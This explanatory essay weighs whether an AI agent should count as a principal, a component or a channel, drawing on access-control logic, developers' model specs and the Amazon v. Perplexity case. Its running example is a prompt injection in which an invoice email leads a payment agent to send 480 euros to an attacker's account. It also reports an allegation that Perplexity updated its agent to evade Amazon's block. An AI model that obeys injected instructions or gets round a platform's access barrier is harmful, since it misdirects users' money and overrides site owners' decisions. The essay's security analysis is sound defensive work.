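# Whether an AI agent should be modeled as a principal, a component or a channel

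## What an AI agent is, and why its classification matters

An AI agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software that runs it in a loop. The model takes in and produces text. The software, which engineers often call the harness, gives the model its context and carries out the actions it proposes, such as searching a mailbox, running a program or sending money. People use agents to answer mail, write code, book travel and pay bills. In all of these jobs, the agent uses somebody's accounts and permissions.

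Most of the systems behind those accounts are older than AI agents, and their designers planned for parties that hold permissions, pieces of machinery, and lines that carry messages. Security engineers and lawyers call these principals, components and channels. An AI agent partly fits all three descriptions. A bank can treat it as a principal by giving it its own identity, as it would a bookkeeper. An engineer can treat it as an unreliable component whose output needs checking. It can also be treated as a channel that only carries its user's orders to the bank, as a telephone line does. The choice affects where a check on the agent's actions sits, whose name goes into the records, and how a dispute over lost money begins.

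In a hypothetical case, Alice has an AI agent that may read her mail and pay invoices of up to 500 euros. She asks it to pay this month's invoices. One email, an invoice for 480 euros, contains an instruction to use a different bank account. The agent pays the 480 euros into that account.

### The agent loop

Engineers from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and other companies are drafting guidance on agents for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In that draft, still a work in progress, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, divide the loop into six steps. With Alice's request, they run as follows:

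1. A user, or another system such as a scheduled job, sends a request. Alice asks for this month's invoices to go out.
2. The harness assembles the context and passes it to the model. The context can include the request, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier steps.
3. The model returns output that selects a tool. Here it might produce a line of structured text that names the mail-search tool and the word "invoice."
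4. The harness calls the tool.
5. The tool returns its result to the harness, which can add it to the context and go back to step 2. Alice's emails enter the context here, including the one with the different account number. On a later pass the model proposes a payment, and the harness sends it.
6. When the loop reaches its stopping condition, the harness may report back to the user.

Only step 3 takes place inside the model. The rest is ordinary software, which programmers can read, test and restrict like any other. (Kasselman and colleagues use the word "agent" for this software alone and treat the model as something it consults. In common usage the word covers both.)

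OpenAI (2025) made a similar distinction in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The application always sets the label that shows where a message came from, while the model generates the message's content and can choose which tool will receive it. So the model can propose "pay 480 euros to this account" without holding the password that makes the payment possible. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to the credentials, because someone might manipulate it into using or disclosing them. This protects Alice's password, but it doesn't stop the harness from sending a bad payment on the model's behalf. Like the sent emails and deleted files that OpenAI gives as examples, a payment can be hard to undo.

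### How a computer system decides who may do what

Most computer security follows what Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) call the access control model in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*. In this model, a source called a principal requests an operation on an object, such as a file, a device or, in Alice's case, a bank account. The object's guard, called the reference monitor, examines each request and grants or refuses it.

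The monitor must determine who made the request, which is authentication, and whether that principal may do what the request asks, which is authorization. The authorization rule is usually stored with the object as an access control list, which specifies the principals that may perform each operation.

People's requests reach the monitor through a channel, such as a network connection, a login session or a message signed with a particular key, and the monitor has to determine from the channel which principal is responsible. Lampson and colleagues built a logic for that inference around a relation they call "speaks for."

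Suppose Alice's bank has issued the assistant its own credentials and listed it as a principal that may pay up to 500 euros from her account. When the payment order for 480 euros arrives, the bank's software verifies the credentials, confirms that the assistant is on the list and the amount is within the limit, and grants the request. Every check works as designed, but the money still goes to the wrong recipient because the list specifies who may pay and how much, but not whom they may pay.

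The trusted computing base is the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Lampson and colleagues contrast this small amount of hardware and software with the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. When something outside the base fails, a well-built system may refuse a request it should have granted, but it will not grant one it should have refused. Alice's setup does not meet that standard, because no other part of it compares the account number with the one her supplier normally uses. The safety of her money depends on the model getting the number right, so the model is inside the trusted computing base for payments of up to 500 euros, whether or not anyone meant to trust it. Above 500 euros, the model is outside the base as long as ordinary software enforces the limit, because nothing the model produces will get a larger payment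 through.

Least privilege is the design rule that each user and program should have only the permissions its job requires. Alice's limit follows this rule and caps what she can lose on any one payment. It could not have stopped this payment, because paying a 480-euro invoice is part of the assistant's job, and the assistant would be useless to her without permission to do it.

### Prompt injection

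The text about the bank account is an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attack works because a language model receives commands and data in one sequence of text. The harness may label Alice's request as user input and the email as tool output, but only the model's training makes it give them different weight. OpenAI gave tool outputs and quoted text "No Authority" in the 2025 Model Spec, so a model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. That exception complicates Alice's case, because she arguably delegated some authority to her invoices by asking for them to be paid. The amounts and account numbers have to come from somewhere, and an honest supplier that changes banks will also write to ask for payment into a new account.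 OpenAI also acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Three meanings of "principal"

So far, "principal" has had its security meaning of an entity to which a computer system attributes requests and grants permissions. People, machines, services, encryption keys and even network addresses can all be principals. Calling something a principal in this sense implies nothing about whether it can own property, sign a contract or understand what it is doing.

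In law, a principal is the person on whose behalf, and under whose control, an agent acts. "Legal principal" is the clearer term in a discussion that covers both fields. A homeowner who hires an estate agent to sell their house is the legal principal in the sale. Whether software can be the agent in that relationship is a separate and disputed question.

AI developers have added a third use of "principal". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave, applies the term to the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It names three types: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and individuals that build products on Claude) and users. Anthropic wants Claude to trust them in roughly that order, but users are entitled to some things that operators cannot override. Everyone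 and everything else in a conversation is a non-principal, including the other party in a negotiation, other AI agents, documents and the results of tool calls. Claude should still care about the interests of the people among them. It should treat instructions in an email as information to consider when deciding how to carry out its principals' wishes.

OpenAI uses much the same arrangement, based on levels of authority. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and a set of easily overridden defaults. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), this "Chain of Command" is the core of the document and is meant to settle which instruction applies when several conflict. OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026),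 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged," although the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties as a separate item. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

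Applied to Alice's payment, the three senses pick out different parties.

| Sense of "principal" | Who counts | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The entity to which the system attributes the request | The assistant, if it has its own credentials; Alice, if it logs in with hers |
| Law | The person for whom, and under whose control, an agent acts | Alice, if the law treats the assistant as an agent at all |
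| Developers' rules | The parties whose instructions the model should follow | The model's developer, the company that built the assistant, and Alice |

An agent can thus be a principal in the security sense without being one in law. Kasselman and colleagues would require every agent to have exactly one unique identifier and credentials that prove the identifier is its own. An assistant that meets this requirement can appear on the bank's access list under its own name, and the bank's software will treat it as the source of the payment order. But the assistant is still paying Alice's debts with her money, and it is not a legal principal because nobody is acting on its behalf.

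A principal in the third sense need not be one in the other two. Anthropic ranks first among Claude's principals, but that does not make Anthropic the party for whom the assistant pays an invoice. An agent can also be a principal to another agent. When one instance of Claude delegates work to others, Anthropic wants them to treat the delegating instance as their operator or user, and wants that instance to treat what they send back as information, not instructions.

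Whoever wrote the text about the bank account is not a principal in any of these senses, but that person's wishes determined where the money went.

### Attribution and answerability

The loss raises two questions that people often confuse. Attribution is the question of which entity performed an action and on whose instruction. Answerability is the question of which person or body must explain the action, pay for it or face a sanction.

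Good engineering makes attribution much easier. Kasselman and colleagues want the identity of the user behind a request to be preserved as the agent passes from system to system, to inform each access decision, and to be recorded in the audit trail. An investigator with these records could establish that Alice made the request, that the assistant sent the payment order, and that the account number first appeared in a particular email. It would be harder to establish on whose instruction the assistant acted, because Alice asked for the payment and the email supplied the destination. A complete log would contain both facts but would not settle which of them counts as the instruction.

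Even a full answer to that question would leave open who bears the loss. It could fall on Alice, her bank, the company that sold her the assistant, the developer of the model or the author of the email. The assistant cannot bear it in practice, because an identifier owns nothing and cannot pay anyone back. Anthropic, a model developer, describes itself as "ultimately responsible for Claude" and holds that operators, by accepting its usage policies, take on responsibility for appropriate use within their own platforms. That is one company's view of how it and its customers divide responsibility. Alice's bank never agreed to it, and a court might divide responsibility differently.

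A party can also be answerable when attribution has failed. If the company behind the assistant had promised to refund any mistaken payment, it would owe Alice 480 euros even if nobody found out what went wrong.

### Three models of one payment

If the agent is a principal, it has its own identity and acts on authority that Alice has delegated to it. She allowed it to pay invoices of up to 500 euros. The questions are then whether that permission covered paying an invoice into an account she had never seen, and how the bank could have known.

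If the agent is modeled as a component, it has no authority of its own, and other parts of the system must either check its output or trust it. On this view, the wrong account number is a foreseeable malfunction. The main questions are why no other part caught the error before the money moved, and what that part could have checked the number against.

In the channel model, the agent is a path that carries someone else's commands or data. The payment order must then be someone else's statement, but it is hard to say whose, because Alice gave the order to pay and whoever wrote the email supplied the account number.

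A designer can use more than one of these models in the same system. They already overlap in the formal theory, because Lampson and colleagues count channels as one kind of principal. Kasselman and colleagues combine the principal and component models in practice. Their agent is an identified party to the outside world, with credentials and an entry in the audit trail, but they do not trust the language model inside it with a password. A designer could build Alice's assistant the same way, so that her bank treats it as a principal and the programmer who writes its harness treats it as an untrusted component.

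## How the theory of authentication defines principals, channels and trusted parts

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and is "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system." Authorization and accountability belong together because the system records whose permission it used for each action, so an investigation starts with the holder of that permission.

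A principal in this sense did not always correspond to one person. An employee could have two principals, a powerful one for valuable files and a weaker one for everyday work, and a committee could share one that it could use only if every member agreed. "Accountability" here is close to attribution, and it does not determine who has to repay Alice.

### Statements, channels and "speaks for"

In the theory that Lampson and colleagues published in 1992, all a principal can do is make statements. They write this as:

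A says s

In "A says s", s can be a request ("pay this invoice") or an assertion ("this key belongs to Alice"). The formula means that the system may proceed as though A had uttered s, even if A is absent or has never seen s. "The key says s" is therefore shorthand for an inference the system may draw, and does not imply that the key speaks or understands anything.

Alice can't make a statement directly to her bank's computer, because channels are the only principals that can. The bank starts from the fact that a message arrived on a certain channel and infers everything about Alice or her assistant from that.

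This is why the three models of an AI agent can overlap. Any agent that orders a payment must send the order on some channel, and that channel is a principal however the designer models the agent. In choosing to model the agent as a principal, a component or a channel, the designer decides what the bank should infer from that order.

Most of these inferences use the "speaks for" relation, written ⇒:

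If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.

If a key speaks for Alice, her bank can treat any message signed with that key as hers. Formally, "A speaks for B" means A = A ∧ B, where A ∧ B is the principal that says something only when A and B both say it. B's agreement therefore adds nothing to A's, so A is at least as powerful as B.

A principal can create such a relation itself, by what the theory calls the handoff axiom:

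If A says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A.

Alice may appoint anyone or anything to speak for her. Lampson and colleagues justify this on the grounds that B could instead have asked A to repeat each statement, with the same effect, provided that A is "competent and accessible." They admit in a footnote that the general axiom is too powerful. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, the fuller 1993 account of the theory, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues declined to adopt the axiom as a general rule, because any member of a group could then add new members. That objection doesn't apply to Alice, who is one person. But a handoff lets the recipient do everything she can do at the bank, and the 1992 advice was to make one only to a recipient you trust as much as yourself.

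The last piece is the bank's access list. Abadi and colleagues write an entry on the list as "A controls s," which abbreviates:

If A says s, then s.

The 1992 theory treats a request as a statement that can be true. The command "read file foo" is read as the claim that it would be a good thing to read file foo. The entry that lets Alice pay from her account therefore commits the bank to accepting that a payment is a good thing whenever Alice says so, and the bank only needs to establish who is speaking.

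### Quoting, roles and delegation

The theory also builds compound principals out of simple ones. The simplest is a principal quoting another, written A | B:

(A | B) says s means that A says B says s.

A role is a way for a principal to limit its own authority. "A as R" is A acting in role R, and the theory defines it through quoting:

A as R = A | R, and A ⇒ (A as R).

For example, a system manager can act as an ordinary user for most of the day to avoid serious mistakes. The second formula means that the manager can do whatever the manager-as-ordinary-user can do, but not the reverse.

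Delegation, written "B for A," is B acting on A's behalf. Its basic axiom is:

A ∧ (B | A) ⇒ (B for A).

So if A makes a statement, and B quotes A as making the same statement, it counts as a statement by B acting for A. The parties need this axiom only once, to set up the delegation. A states that B may act for it, and B accepts. From then on B only has to quote A:

If A has delegated to B, and B says A says s, then (B for A) says s.

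In *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (1994), Wobber, Abadi and colleagues describe a working system built on these rules. They point out that after a handoff the server sees only A, whereas after a delegation it sees both parties, and "the identity of the delegate is not forgotten." Taos applied delegation even to an ordinary login. A user who logged in got the identity "machine for user" rather than the user's identity alone, because every user request involves the machine and its operating system.

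### Alice's payment written three ways

"Pay X" means the order to pay 480 euros into account X, the account named in the email. How Alice connected the assistant to the bank determines what the bank may conclude.

Suppose she logs in to the bank herself and lets the assistant use the session. The bank can then reason as follows:

1. Alice says (Session ⇒ Alice). Her login makes this statement.
2. Session ⇒ Alice, by the handoff axiom.
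3. Session says "pay X." This is the order that arrives.
4. Alice says "pay X," because the session speaks for her.

Alice may pay from her own account, so the bank grants the request. Its proof does not mention the assistant. The bank also does not apply the 500-euro limit, because that limit is on the assistant and the bank treats the request as coming from Alice alone. Line 4 is correct in the theory because Alice agreed in line 1 to have the session's statements treated as hers, although it is false as a record of what she typed.

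A weaker form of "speaks for" would help somewhat. Lampson and colleagues mention one that holds only for certain statements, and Howell and Kotz (1999), in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, extended the theory to restricted delegations of this kind. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It treats unconditional "speaks for" as full delegation and adds forms limited by scope, by condition or by how many times an agent may pass on its authority. If the session spoke for Alice only on payments of up to 500 euros, the bank could enforce her limit again. It would still pay 480 euros into account X unless the restriction covered payees as well as amounts.

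Now suppose the assistant has its own key, and Alice delegates to it:

1. Alice says (Agent | Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice). She delegates.
2. Agent | Alice says the same thing. The assistant's side accepts.
3. Agent | Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice, from lines 1 and 2 by the delegation axiom and handoff.
4. Key says Alice says "pay X." The order arrives, signed with the assistant's key.
5. Agent says Alice says "pay X," because the key speaks for the assistant.
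6. (Agent for Alice) says "pay X," from lines 3 and 5.

The bank's list allows "Agent for Alice" to pay up to 500 euros, so it grants this request as well. In several ways this is a better arrangement than the shared session. The assistant appears in the proof, and the bank can enforce the limit. It could also refuse a delegate with a bad record, just as Abadi and colleagues imagine a file server that refuses a workstation it knows to be malicious, even when a legitimate user has logged in there. The 1992 system gave delegations a lifetime of about 30 minutes, so that they lapsed unless someone renewed them. Current designs for agents divide the work in much the same way. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), identity binding establishes who acts for whom, delegation bounds the authority that passes to the agent, and services enforce the limits. (The access tokens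 of the OAuth standard are a common way to carry those limits.)

None of this stops the diverted payment. Alice made the statement in line 1 before the assistant opened the email, and it covers whatever the assistant later attributes to her, up to the limit on the list. Abadi and colleagues define "for" with an imaginary delegation server, D, that backs the delegate. Whenever the assistant says that Alice says something, D says that Alice says it too. Nobody needs to build D, and they remark that it may be better not to, since an imaginary server cannot be attacked. Because D's backing follows automatically from the assistant's statement, it adds no evidence about what Alice wanted. Her assistant is now what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

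In the third arrangement, the model is not a principal at all. Only the harness has a key, and it makes no claim about Alice:

1. Key says "pay X."
2. Harness says "pay X," because the bank has registered the key to the harness.

The proof stops at "Harness says" because neither "Alice says" nor "Harness for Alice says" follows from it, so the outcome depends on the bank's rule. If only Alice is on the list, the bank refuses. If the list lets the harness make any payment up to 500 euros, the bank pays, because any number the model produces becomes the harness's statement once the harness copies it into an order. In that case, the model is still part of the trusted computing base, although it is not a principal.

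The bank has at least two ways to require a check on the account number. Its list could allow the harness to pay only accounts that Alice has approved before. The bank would then refuse to pay account X, but it would also refuse the new account of an honest supplier that has changed banks. Or the list could name the joint principal Harness ∧ Alice, so that the bank would pay only if Alice confirmed the same order, including the account number, over her own channel. This protects her if she notices that the number is wrong. Both rules would also work when the assistant acts as "Agent for Alice." If Alice and the assistant share a session, the rules would also restrict Alice's own payments, because the bank can't tell the two apart.

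*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) starts from assumptions close to those of this third arrangement. It treats the software that issues identities and enforces permissions as trusted, and it assumes that an attacker may fully control any agent's model output. It then sets five goals. A hijacked agent must not exceed its delegated authority, each further delegation must only narrow that authority, a stolen credential must not work elsewhere, the authority must be quick to revoke, and every privileged action must be traceable to a chain of delegation. A system could meet all five and still pay 480 euros into account X, because the payment is within the delegated authority and fully traceable. The paper also acknowledges that the design depends heavily on the identities being genuine.

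### What a quotation proves

The delegation proof depends on line 5, "Agent says Alice says 'pay X.'" Lampson and colleagues state that a quotation does not mean the quoted party said it, since the one quoting "could be mistaken or lying." The same is always true of an agent that reports its user's wishes. The bank knows what the agent claims Alice wants, but has received nothing from Alice herself about this payment.

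In the 1992 system, the parts that did the quoting had simple jobs. A relay decrypted a message and passed it on with a label showing which key had encrypted it, and the operating system labeled each message with the process that had sent it. A programmer can check whether software copies a label correctly, but the assistant interprets what it quotes. Alice typed a general request to pay her invoices, and the assistant produced an order with an amount and an account number and attributed it to her.

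Was the quotation accurate? The theory offers a way to approach this, because one of its axioms carries statements through implications:

If A says s, and A says that s implies t, then A says t.

So Alice said "pay X" if she also said that paying her invoices means paying whatever account each email names. She never typed that, and her request arguably implied at most "pay the accounts my suppliers ask for." To conclude from this that it should pay account X, the assistant also needs the premise that the text about the new account really came from the supplier.

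The assistant would have reported what it had read more accurately as "Agent says Email says Supplier says 'use account X.'" No axiom leads from this chain to "Agent says Alice says 'pay X.'" The email would have to speak for the supplier, and Alice would have to trust the supplier on account numbers. The assistant skipped both steps, and the bank could not have noticed because it received only the final order in Alice's name.

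A signed delegation doesn't fill this gap. Abadi and colleagues compare it with a simpler scheme in which B sends a request and names A, with no certificate from A. The server has evidence that B attributes the request to A, but none that A appointed B. They find this unsatisfactory in general and prefer to have A sign a certificate. The certificate shows that Alice appointed the assistant, but not that the assistant quotes her correctly afterwards. In their informal description, B speaks for A "possibly after some checking that s is reasonable." The formula has no symbol for this checking, so the bank can't tell from the proof whether anyone did it.

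Alice could give the bank stronger evidence by digitally signing an order that includes the account number. A signed message is equally good evidence no matter who carries it, so the bank would not need the assistant's word for anything. But Alice would then have to find and check the account numbers herself, which is a large part of the job she wanted to delegate.

Research on AI assistants has not yet found a reliable substitute. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews studies in which an assistant's work affects people other than its user. It found no response shown to reliably prevent invalid authorization or bad evidence from influencing a consequential action. In the cases it covers, an invalid authorization could still lead to a supposedly controlled action, and poisoned evidence could end up in a completed transaction. The review covers one body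 of literature and does not show that a reliable response is impossible. A narrow system such as invoice payment may be easier to secure than assistants in general.

### Whether a language model can fill a role

Lampson and colleagues treat acting in a role as much the same as running a program, and they assume that a program is "something that obeys a specification." They give no formal rule for people, who can simply decide to act in a role, but they describe a procedure for machines. The computer calculates a digest, a short fingerprint of the program's text, and a trusted certifier states that this digest speaks for the program's name. If the program is called Accounting, the computer can then make statements as "Computer as Accounting," and a server that trusts the computer to run Accounting will grant its requests.

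Part of this procedure carries over easily to AI agents. A model's weights are a file, so they have a digest, and the company behind Alice's assistant could certify exactly which model and harness it runs. The certifier's statement that the text obeys the specification is harder to carry over, because it is only as good as the grounds for believing it. For a conventional payment program, someone can read the code and confirm that the account number always comes from the supplier's record. For a language model, the nearest thing to a specification is a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI has acknowledged its models do not fully follow. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the model will follow Alice's request or a line in an email, and a small change in the email's wording may change which one it follows.

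Ordinary programs have bugs too, and the theory required only a certifier's word, not proof, that a program meets its specification. So a language model differs from an accounting program in degree, by how much evidence supports the certificate. That difference still matters a great deal to Alice, because the person who wants her money can choose the text that the model reads.

Roles have a second use that doesn't depend on obedience. Abadi and colleagues recommend them for running untrusted software with reduced powers, and suggest a role named "untrusted-software." Code that starts in such a role cannot recover the full powers of whoever launched it. The harness could similarly send every order that originates with the model as "Harness as Model." The bank might then allow 500 euros for those orders, and more for payments a programmer has fixed in advance, such as the rent. In the formal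 theory, "Harness as Model" is itself a principal. An engineer who regards the model as an unreliable part may therefore still want an entry for it on the access list, so that the bank can trust it less.

### What the theory leaves out

Lampson and colleagues set aside secrecy and do not consider information flow, the study of where data may travel once someone has read it. Suppose the email had asked for copies of Alice's bank statements. The assistant may read her statements and may send mail, so a monitor that follows the theory approves both requests, and no axiom connects the two. Some later logics do track such flows. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) adds the condition that information must be allowed to flow from the context of a handoff to the principal whose authority is handed over. Without this condition, someone with access to that principal's secrets could infer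 something about the context.

The theory's formulas also don't represent time. The designers added expiry dates informally, which protects Alice if someone obtains an old delegation. An expiry date would not have helped with the invoice, because her delegation was in force, as she intended.

Language models often make false statements, and the axioms of a logic determine what else follows when a principal makes one. *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023) recounts a 2008 result by Martín Abadi, who co-wrote the 1992 theory. In classical logic, if an axiom states that every principal says whatever is true, then a principal who supports one false statement counts as supporting every statement. The 1992 theory avoids this by requiring only that principals say what is provable, so the assistant can give one wrong account number without being counted as supporting every other statement.

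The omission that matters most for Alice is that "A says s" records a source and a content, but not why A made the statement. Because every decision comes with a formal proof, Lampson and colleagues could promise an audit trail with "a complete account of what access was granted and why." The "why" is a chain of certificates and rules. For the diverted payment, it would show that the assistant held valid authority from Alice and stayed within its limit, but not that the account number came from a stranger's email. The theory was never meant for judging this. Its stated purpose is to make assumptions about trust explicit, so that people can look at the consequences and decide whether they like them. In Alice's case, the explicit assumption is hard to accept, because it is that any payment of up to 500 euros is a good one if her assistant says so.

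The closest the theory comes to judging reasons is requiring a second principal to make the same statement. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents require this. It counts a language model as a principal if the system can attribute contributions to that model individually, and it examined 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. In two restricted modes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes required both the assistant and a reviewer. In the "Full Access" mode, the assistant could bring about all 599 alone. The two restricted modes get the same score, although the reviewer is a human user in one and another language model in the other. The score is based on how many principals must take part, so it doesn't distinguish a reviewer that checks each request from one that approves them all.

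## The agent as a channel for its user's commands

This model treats an AI agent as a more convenient keyboard, so whatever the agent does counts as its user's own action. Alice used to pay her invoices by typing account numbers and amounts into her bank's website, and now she types one sentence to her agent. The bank receives a payment order either way and should treat it as hers.

Engineers implement the model through impersonation, in which the agent acts with the user's own credentials and the system identifies only the user. The formal version is the handoff from Alice to her session.

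### How people build it

The simplest method is to give the agent the user's password. The agent's software types it into the login page, and the site opens an ordinary session in the user's name. Someone has to store the password between visits, which can cause a dispute. Amazon says that Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, appears to capture and store Amazon customers' credentials. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, anything a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. Both statements could be true, because ordinary software can store a password and enter it without the language model ever seeing it. The login will still show only the customer's name.

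A user can also give the agent a copy of a session cookie, a short string that a website sends to the browser after a login. The browser sends it back with every request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. With the copy, the agent can often continue the session without the password. It may also not need the code that the site sends to the user's phone, because the user has already entered it.

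A browser agent doesn't need a password or a copied cookie, because it works in a window where the user has already logged in. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini's account of a case about Comet, explains that when the Assistant shops, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The requests to the shop come from the user's browser.

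Coding agents often run on a developer's computer under the developer's account. The operating system decides what a program may do largely by checking which account started it. Unless something else restricts the agent, it can therefore read, change and delete any file that the developer can.

### The case for the model

The best argument for the channel model is that it creates no new authority. Alice's assistant can do only what Alice could already do at the bank, so the bank adds nothing to its access list and nobody has to decide how much to trust the assistant.

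Treating the agent as a channel also adds nothing new to administer. The agent can immediately use almost any site that lets people log in, even if the site's owners have never thought about agents. A company that gave each agent its own identity would have to issue credentials, set permissions, and withdraw both when the agent's job ended.

The user also remains responsible. If the assistant orders the wrong thing, Alice can't blame the software, because in this model it is only her way of placing an order. That gives her a reason to choose the assistant carefully and watch what it does.

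### Whether an agent can stand for its user

The model depends on an argument about when a channel may stand for a person:

1. A channel may stand for its user if it carries the user's statements unaltered and carries nobody else's, and only then.
2. An AI agent carries its user's statements unaltered.
3. An AI agent carries nobody else's statements.
4. So an AI agent may stand for its user.

The general rule in line 1 explains why a bank can rely on a keyboard and an encrypted connection. When Alice types 480, the bank receives 480, and the encryption prevents anyone else from adding an order. If the connection changed numbers or let strangers add orders, the bank would have no good reason to treat what arrived as hers. The 1992 theory of authentication does not require this rule, because Alice's consent is enough for a handoff, but few people would knowingly consent to a connection that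 changed their words.

Taken literally, "unaltered" would exclude a lot of software that nobody worries about. A browser that fills in Alice's saved address sends words she did not type that day, but she typed them once, the browser copies them exactly, and she can see them before submitting them. By contrast, a language model told to "pay this month's invoices" has to decide which emails count as invoices, whether a reminder is a second bill, and which figure to use if the email and the attached invoice disagree. The bank attributes the resulting orders to Alice, although she made none of these choices.

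The channel model describes an agent better when the user's instruction is more specific. "Pay 480 euros to the account I used last month" leaves the agent little to fill in, so the model is a fair approximation. But people mostly want agents so that they can give vaguer instructions, which the model fits less well.

The claim that an agent carries only its user's statements is harder to defend. The account number in Alice's payment order came from whoever wrote the email. Comet's Assistant works from screenshots of web pages, so its input includes whatever sellers have written there about their products. Some designs label each piece of text with its source, but an impersonating agent doesn't pass those labels to the bank.

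An agent's commands may also come from its maker. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the appeals court's finding in the Comet case that the Assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers." If a company's servers only work out how to carry out the customer's request, they could count as part of the channel. But if the company adjusted its servers to favor certain sellers, the agent's clicks would carry the company's wishes as well as the customer's, and the customer probably couldn't tell by watching.

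Alice can repair both failures for a single order by confirming it before it goes out, provided that she really checks it.

A defender of the model could drop the claim that Alice said "pay account X" and still hold her responsible for the payment. She chose the assistant, gave it her login and benefits from its work, while the bank may not know that it exists. These are reasonable grounds for making her bear the loss, although the company that built the assistant knows far more than she does about how it fails. Whether the law would hold her to a contract that the assistant made is a separate question. Her responsibility for the payment would not make it true that she chose account X, and it would give the bank no reason to record that she did.

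### Lost proof of who acted

*Back to the Future* is an August 2026 blog post by two identity specialists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. One of its main concerns is what the bank can record. The post calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts." When an agent logs in as its user, the system can verify only that somebody had the user's credentials.

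The result is a loss of non-repudiation, which is proof of who acted that is strong enough to withstand a later denial. NIST names financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that require it. Both Alice and the bank need it. If she tells the bank that she never ordered a payment to account X, the bank can see her session in its log but can't tell whether she or her assistant sent the order. If the bank suspects her of inventing the story to get her money back, she may have trouble proving it true. The evidence might exist elsewhere. HaystackID, which covers digital evidence, points out that records of an agent's actions can be split across the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems, and the bank controls at most one of these.

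NIST makes the same objection to agents that run under a local user account, where they can impersonate the user and have all of the user's access. Agents with broad instructions may try many routes to a goal very quickly, and NIST's post warns that they could delete entire datasets or codebases. This weakens the argument that the channel model creates no new authority. The user's permissions stay the same, but they were safe partly because a person uses them slowly and usually notices a mistake before deleting everything.

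Copying credentials adds a risk of theft. Many services accept "bearer" tokens, which work for any person or program that presents them, and a copied session cookie usually works the same way. NIST reports that people often leave bearer tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Engineers can fix some of these problems while keeping the channel model. They can run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. They can also use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a particular key so that a thief who steals only the token can't use it. Neither measure restores non-repudiation, because under the channel model there is no need to distinguish the agent from the user. NIST therefore wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Delegation tokens provide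 this binding.

Asking the user to approve more actions is an unreliable substitute. Attackers already flood people with login prompts until they approve one to make the prompts stop, and NIST expects users of "overly chatty" agents to develop the same habit. The log would then show that Alice clicked "allow," but not that she read the request. An agent that asks its user for a password in the middle of a task also ends up impersonating the user again.

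The post draws on public comments and discussions with people who build and use agents, and it does not measure how often any of these failures occur. Its case against impersonation is strongest for companies that run their own agents, because they can issue those agents identities. An online shop has little or no control over the identity of an agent that a customer brings, and NIST acknowledges that work on agent credentials for consumers is still at an early stage. NIST expects credential sharing to keep spreading unless the secure method is also easy to use.

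### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known court case about such an agent is Amazon's suit against Perplexity. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize the company's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

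Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization. The court therefore had to decide who accesses Amazon's computers when a customer sends the Assistant there, and whether the customer's permission is enough.

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon," as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had already held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform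 may revoke a third party's access even if users voluntarily shared their credentials with that party, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. On this view, users who share their passwords do not pass on their own right to use the site.

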